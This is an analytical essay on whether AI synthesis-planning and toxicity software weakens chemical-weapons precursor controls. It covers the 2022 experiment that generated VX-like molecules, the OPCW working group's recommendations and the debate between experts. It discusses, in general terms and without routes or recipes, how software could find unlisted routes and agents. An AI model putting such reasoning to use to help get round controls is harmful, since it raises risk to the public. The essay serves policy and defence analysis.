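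The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban also uses machine learning to pick out explosions in signals from 306 stations around the world. According to Defense News, the network helped dispel rumours of an Iranian test after earthquakes in October 2024. The network is a strong check on testing, but a state whose test it detects has already obtained its material and built a device.

The OPCW was at an earlier stage in 2025, and its working group was still drafting recommendations. Members thought AI could spot anomalies in monitoring data and analyse environmental samples automatically, but warned that states or others could use the same techniques to evade detection or generate misleading data. AI cannot make up for a loss of access. For the Iranian sites that remain closed to the IAEA, the agency's software can analyse little besides satellite images and open sources.

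## AI discovery of synthesis routes and toxic molecules

Buyers need a licence only for controlled goods, so a chemist who could make the same agent from unlisted chemicals, or make a different agent, would not have to forge one and would have less to explain to the seller. Two kinds of software that drug companies routinely use could help find such routes and agents. One is used to plan how to make a molecule, and the other to predict how toxic it will be.

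### How the software works

Vanillin, which gives vanilla most of its flavour, is a harmless example. Vanilla pods supply only a small part of what the food industry uses, and manufacturers have made the rest from petrochemicals, clove oil and a by-product of papermaking. To find a new route, a chemist can work backwards, asking which simpler molecules could become vanillin in one step, then which could become those, until every branch ends in something a supplier sells. If each molecule has ten plausible predecessors, there are 100,000 possible five-step routes. Retrosynthesis software learns from databases of past reactions which steps tend to work, then searches the branches and ranks the routes, for example by length or cost. A laboratory still has to test the resulting plan.

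Toxicity software estimates a molecule's effects from its structure, based on laboratory measurements of other molecules. A company with a hundred ideas for a new flavouring could use it to drop the riskiest before making any of them. Generative models propose new molecules and use such estimates to select which to keep.

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of an expert working group, cites a 2018 study in which toxicity software reached 87 per cent balanced accuracy across nine tests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic chemicals correctly identified as toxic and the share of harmless chemicals correctly identified as harmless. Repeated animal tests agreed with one another only 81 per cent of the time. The software was trained on experimental results, so this doesn't make it more reliable than an experiment.

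When extremely toxic molecules are rare, even software with good accuracy can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 of a million candidate molecules are extremely toxic, and that the software correctly classifies 87 per cent of both the toxic molecules and the others. It would flag 870 of the toxic molecules and about 130,000 of the others. More than 99 per cent of its warnings would be wrong, and only laboratory work could identify which flagged molecules were extremely toxic.

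### The objection to lists

A control list constrains only the people who need something on it. If a government tried to stop the production of vanillin by licensing clove oil, a factory that used the papermaking by-product could legally continue, largely unaffected. If the government licensed all the known starting materials, a chemist could still legally look for another route or switch to ethylvanillin, a different molecule with a similar taste.

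Software that proposes other synthesis routes, or other molecules with the same effect, could weaken precursor controls, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and export lists, even if every purchase followed the rules. This weakness predates AI. Soviet chemists developed the Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s, and the schedules did not cover them until after the Salisbury poisoning. That took a state weapons programme, however, and the worry is that software will make the search easy enough for others.

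### The 2022 experiment

The best-known demonstration came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that looks for drugs against rare and communicable diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company received an invitation in 2020 to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. Two of its scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, decided to see what their generative software would produce if they set it to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

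The software produced about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac computer. They included the nerve agent VX, other known warfare agents and many new structures, some of which the software rated as more toxic than VX. Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues published the result in 2022 and briefed the White House. They did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could. They were uneasy about having gone this far, so they decided not to narrow down the results.

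The best evidence that the output was more than noise is that it included known agents absent from the training data, although the researchers had steered the software towards molecules like VX. There is much weaker evidence that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX. The toxicity model was trained mainly on pesticides, pollutants and drugs, and its predictions are least reliable for molecules very different from these, as the new ones were.

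Critics focused on the step from predicting a molecule to making it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory might not be possible in practice. She also thought it was premature to regulate the software before someone showed that it could readily help build a weapon. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought the speed of the search could still accelerate weapons work.

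In the Asimov Press essay *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, Chris Bassil argues that the obstacles drug developers face, including unstable molecules, raw materials, manufacturing capacity and regulatory oversight, partly explain why AI had not produced miracle drugs. He expects that they would probably hold back new poisons too, at least in the near term. Rosenzweig (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the drug industry in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*. He concedes that synthesis is not trivial, but says companies do it all the time and sees no reason why it should be less feasible for toxins than for drugs.

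The comparison with drugs leads Bassil to overstate the difficulty. A drug has to be safe as well as effective, and many candidates fail for reasons that would not matter to someone making a poison. But drug companies also have laboratories, trained staff and willing suppliers. Rosenzweig's argument therefore holds for a government or a large company, and is much weaker for a group that has to hide.

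Most attackers also have no shortage of toxic molecules to choose from. Chemists have known extremely lethal agents for decades, so a group that cannot make one of them gains little from the experiment's list of 40,000 more. A new molecule is useful mainly if it evades the controls, detectors or medical treatments that exist for known agents, and the researchers did not test whether any of the molecules would.

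### What has changed since

In 2022, using such software usually meant writing code or working for an organisation with a licence. Jogalekar (2025), in *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that free language models now let people request the same kinds of analysis in ordinary sentences. AI agents can also now link several stages of design and evaluation and pursue a broad goal with little guidance.

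Some molecules predicted by AI have also been made, at least in medicine. The OPCW working group notes that several drug candidates designed with AI have reached the second phase of clinical trials, and that some projects have cut the early stages of development to two or three years. This weakens Bassil's argument from the absence of results. But two or three years is still slow for well-funded companies working openly.

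Officials have become more worried. In October 2026, Cassandra Simmons-Brown, a senior Pentagon official responsible for chemical defence, told a conference in London that "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones were rapidly lowering the barriers to acquiring and using chemical weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats* quotes her remarks but gives no evidence for them. The remarks show that the Pentagon takes the problem seriously, but they do not establish how far the barriers have fallen.

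### The OPCW working group

The most thorough official assessment is the OPCW working group's. Its 15 members, from 14 countries, worked through 2025, heard 26 presentations and agreed on their findings by consensus. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides on the report, Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain that the group kept to scientific and technical questions and left political ones to the OPCW's director-general and member states. The findings therefore cover what the tools can do but not how likely anyone is to misuse them.

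The group named four historical obstacles to illicit production of warfare agents: tacit knowledge, access to precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains. It found that planning software now helps with work that used to depend on experience, such as finding a route and choosing reaction conditions, and judged that this makes planning easier and faster. The chapter on synthesis relies on reviews of the technology and doesn't report how often proposed routes succeed in a laboratory, the figure that would best settle the dispute over precursor lists.

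The software is also easy to access. Some companies offer it over the internet or install it at a customer's site, and some tools are open source, so anyone can run them on their own computer. The OPCW group found that some suppliers do little or nothing to verify their users.

Automated laboratories could do some of the manual work. Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions over the internet, and the provider's robots carry them out. A self-driving laboratory also uses the results of each experiment to choose the next one. The working group cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. It considers automated laboratories most common in advanced research but expects them to spread as commercial versions improve.

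With planning software and a remote laboratory, someone could in principle design a complex molecule and have it made without handling the precursors or running the equipment. A government that watches purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of this activity. However, the laboratory would still have to buy the chemicals and would receive the customer's instructions. The check on customers would move from the chemical seller to the laboratory, which is why the group wants remote laboratories to verify users and keep records of their jobs.

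The group expects automation to reduce the need for expertise, because software would choose the conditions and improve the process while machines did the physical work. Novices in the 2026 biology trial received advice but had to do the laboratory work by hand, so their poor results are weak evidence of what someone could do with a robotic laboratory. The group offers no comparable trial, and its evidence on "deskilling" comes partly from synthetic biology.

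As design work moves to computers, signs of misuse may appear there before anyone buys a chemical. The group suggests watching for requests about scheduled or highly toxic chemicals made without a legitimate reason, unusual or escalating patterns of queries, anonymous access for sensitive work, and rapid trials of new precursors. It wants experts from member states to turn these into a list and keep it current. It also counts accidents and ignorance as misuse, so a warning sign does not necessarily mean someone intends harm.

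Most alarms from these indicators would be false, because toxicologists, pesticide makers and the OPCW's own laboratories also ask about dangerous molecules. The indicators would also miss anyone using open-source software on a private computer, because only the operator of a service can see its queries.

The group made 16 recommendations in five areas.

| Area | What the group recommended |
|---|---|
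| Monitoring | Follow AI in general and automated laboratories in particular, with technical assessments and practical exercises |
| Outreach | Work with outside bodies on AI safety; keep a current list of companies that offer synthesis planning; form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals; develop indicators of misuse |
| Verification | Process declarations with AI and have people check the results; find other inspection tasks that AI could improve; evaluate models that identify chemicals |
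| Staff and training | Hire AI specialists; train inspectors with extended reality and simulated plants; build a secure chatbot; use AI to map molecules around known agents and find unlisted routes |
| Help for member states | Teach states about AI, misuse and data management; pair states that are advanced in AI with those that are not |

Half of these concern how the OPCW could use AI in its own work. Only about four relate directly to the weakness of lists: monitoring automated laboratories, tracking software companies, developing indicators and searching for unlisted routes.

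The search for unlisted routes is the most relevant. The OPCW group says it could reveal "blind spots" where somebody might get round the schedules. The group also says that known agents have thousands of potential chemical relatives that may be as lethal but fall outside current controls. Neither statement proves that anyone could use such a route or molecule, but the OPCW's own advisers consider the objection serious enough to investigate.

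### Collapse or incremental gains

Jogalekar goes much further than the working group and argues that AI is "collapsing the precursor barrier". He says software can find both unlisted ingredients and unlisted molecules that act like known agents, while the lists change slowly: a Novichok entered the schedules 27 months after its first use. He also says there is no public record of an amateur trying to make a nerve agent, and credits this to controls on precursors. If he is right, the controls have been very valuable, and losing them would do serious harm.

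Bajema and Zarka, writing a month later, called AI's effect on chemical weapons "incremental gains, not a revolution". They expect AI to find routes around export controls but see little demand for those routes while established methods work. They also point to obstacles in the later stages, where builders need practical skill and large quantities of precursors, and risk poisoning themselves or being caught.

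The two sides largely agree about the software but disagree about which obstacle is the main one. Jogalekar thinks that getting restricted precursors has been the hard part of a nerve agent attack and that delivery is comparatively easy. The Tokyo attack fits this poorly, because Aum Shinrikyo obtained its chemicals and then failed at purity and dispersal. The Vienna argument about incentives also has a gap, because existing methods are enough only for a builder who can get the ingredients. Someone stopped by a precursor control has good reason to look for another route.

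Neither side has direct evidence. Jogalekar relies on the 2022 experiment and on how industry uses the tools, and cites no case of anyone using a proposed route to evade a control. Bajema and Zarka rely on expert opinion, and their survey is now more than a year old. Their conclusions also differ less than their headlines do. Jogalekar writes that AI makes nerve agent attacks "marginally but consequentially more probable", and Bajema and Zarka write that AI may marginally lower the barrier for new proliferators. Jogalekar's "collapsing" is hard to reconcile with his "marginally", which suits his evidence better.

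### From a proposed route to an agent

A new route weakens precursor control only if it works, its ingredients are obtainable and somebody can carry it out at the necessary scale.

Routes often fail because every step has to succeed. If each of eight steps has a 90 per cent chance of working as predicted, the whole route has a 43 per cent chance. At 70 per cent a step, the figure is about 6 per cent. The software's training databases also overrepresent successful reactions, because chemists publish far fewer of their failed ones.

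Software can make up for each route's low chance of success by proposing many routes. With ten independent routes at 6 per cent each, the chance that at least one works is about 45 per cent. But somebody has to try them, possibly all ten, with dangerous chemicals and without expert help when something goes wrong. Automated laboratories matter most at this point because they are good at repeated trials. A state programme can run the trials with its own chemists, but for an isolated group they take money and time and increase the risk of being discovered.

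An ingredient that is on no control list can still be hard to buy. It may be expensive, made by only a few companies, or sold only to established laboratories. The software can find a product in a catalogue, but the seller may still refuse the customer. If nobody will sell an unlisted ingredient, the builder has to make it, which lengthens the route and may lead back to a chemical that governments control. The need to buy ingredients offers the least protection where they have large ordinary markets, and outsiders cannot say how often that would be the case for nerve agents.

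Producing larger amounts adds further problems. If each step keeps 80 per cent of the material, four steps keep 41 per cent and eight keep 17 per cent, so the longer route needs about two and a half times as much starting material for the same amount of product. Larger batches are also harder to cool, because a vessel twice as big in every dimension holds eight times as much but has only four times the surface to lose heat through. A process that works in a small flask may therefore fail or become dangerous in a large one, and planning a route with software does not solve the problem of running it in bulk.

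In the terms used for precursors, an unlisted route raises M, the chance of obtaining the material, but an unfamiliar one may lower K, the chance of turning it into a weapon. Suppose, with invented values, that a group starts with M = 0.1, K = 0.1 and D = 0.5, for a total chance of 0.005. A new route that raised M to 0.6 would multiply the total by six if K stayed the same. If K fell to 0.03, the total would be 0.009, less than twice the original. If K fell below about 0.017, the total would be lower than the original.

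Skilled chemists would lose less K on an unfamiliar route and so keep more of the gain. The most plausible beneficiary is therefore a state with competent chemists that has to import its precursors, as Iraq did in the 1980s. Such states are also the main target of export controls. An amateur starts with a lower K and is less likely to notice that the software's plan is wrong.

### What could make up for gaps in the lists

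The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion already bans any chemical the software might find if someone makes it for a weapon. Because the criterion requires proof of purpose, it is more useful for prosecuting someone already caught than for detecting a shipment. Its main value is that police and intelligence services can act on other evidence without waiting for the Convention to be amended.

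Governments can also list families of chemicals instead of single ones. Several entries in the schedules already do this by defining a common core and allowing the parts attached to it to vary, so one entry covers many molecules, including some that nobody has made. Such an entry can still cover a known agent after small changes, but not a molecule with a different core. Broader families also include more legitimate products, and officials find it harder to check whether a shipment belongs to a family than to look up a name, though software can help.

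Jogalekar would go further and control chemicals by what they do in the body. Such a "function first" rule would cover molecules that look nothing like known agents, but it would also cover medicines, since some Alzheimer's drugs act on the same enzyme as VX. A rule based on potency might separate the medicines from the weapons, but the potency of a molecule that has not been made would have to be predicted, which would produce false alarms.

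He also wants the list to include plausible synthesis routes for each agent, with unlisted precursors flagged. This would show governments where controls are weak, but publishing it would also help weapon makers. Keeping it secret would avoid that problem, but companies would not know which additional chemicals to refuse to sell. The OPCW would face the same choice with any gap it found, because publicly listing a chemical would lead compliant sellers to control it but would also alert buyers who can go to other sellers.

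Suppliers can ask customers what they want a chemical for, even if it is not listed, and AI may help them connect suspicious orders. The working group wants cloud laboratories to check their users and look for suspicious experiments too. Such screening is probably the most practical defence against a route that uses unlisted chemicals, because it depends on the buyer's explanation instead of the molecule. But an ordinary chemical arouses little suspicion, and careful suppliers lose business to careless ones unless all of them follow the same rules.

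Limits on the software could apply earlier. Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues proposed waiting lists, checks on users' credentials and online access that lets the owner restrict what the software returns. The OPCW group adds filters for dangerous requests and tests of models before release, an approach it borrows from proposals for biology. Developers of large language models already have safeguards against chemical misuse. But a filter has to identify danger using either a list, which has gaps, or a prediction, which can raise false alarms. Drug companies also keep their molecules secret from software suppliers, so the suppliers cannot see misuse, as Jogalekar notes.

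None of these limits applies to open-source programs that people have already downloaded, and the OPCW has no mandate to regulate AI. The working group suggests that the OPCW contribute to certification standards and persuade companies to adopt safeguards, but this may bring in only responsible suppliers.

The same software can help defenders prepare. Little public information exists about the nerve agents added to the schedules in 2020, and the working group thinks predictions could help the OPCW choose protective equipment and build reference data for detectors before an attack. Errors also matter less to defenders, because a wrong prediction leads them to run an unnecessary laboratory test, while a builder who trusts one may waste months or be poisoned.

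### Why no new route replaces fissile material

A chemical reaction rearranges atoms and leaves their nuclei unchanged. Vanillin can come from clove oil or petrochemicals because both contain the carbon, hydrogen and oxygen it needs, all of which are abundant. A nuclear explosive needs particular nuclei, which no chemical reaction can produce.

Retrosynthesis software therefore cannot find an alternative starting material. It might suggest better chemistry for preparing uranium for enrichment or for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, which could make a state's programme cheaper or easier to hide. But both processes begin with nuclear material.
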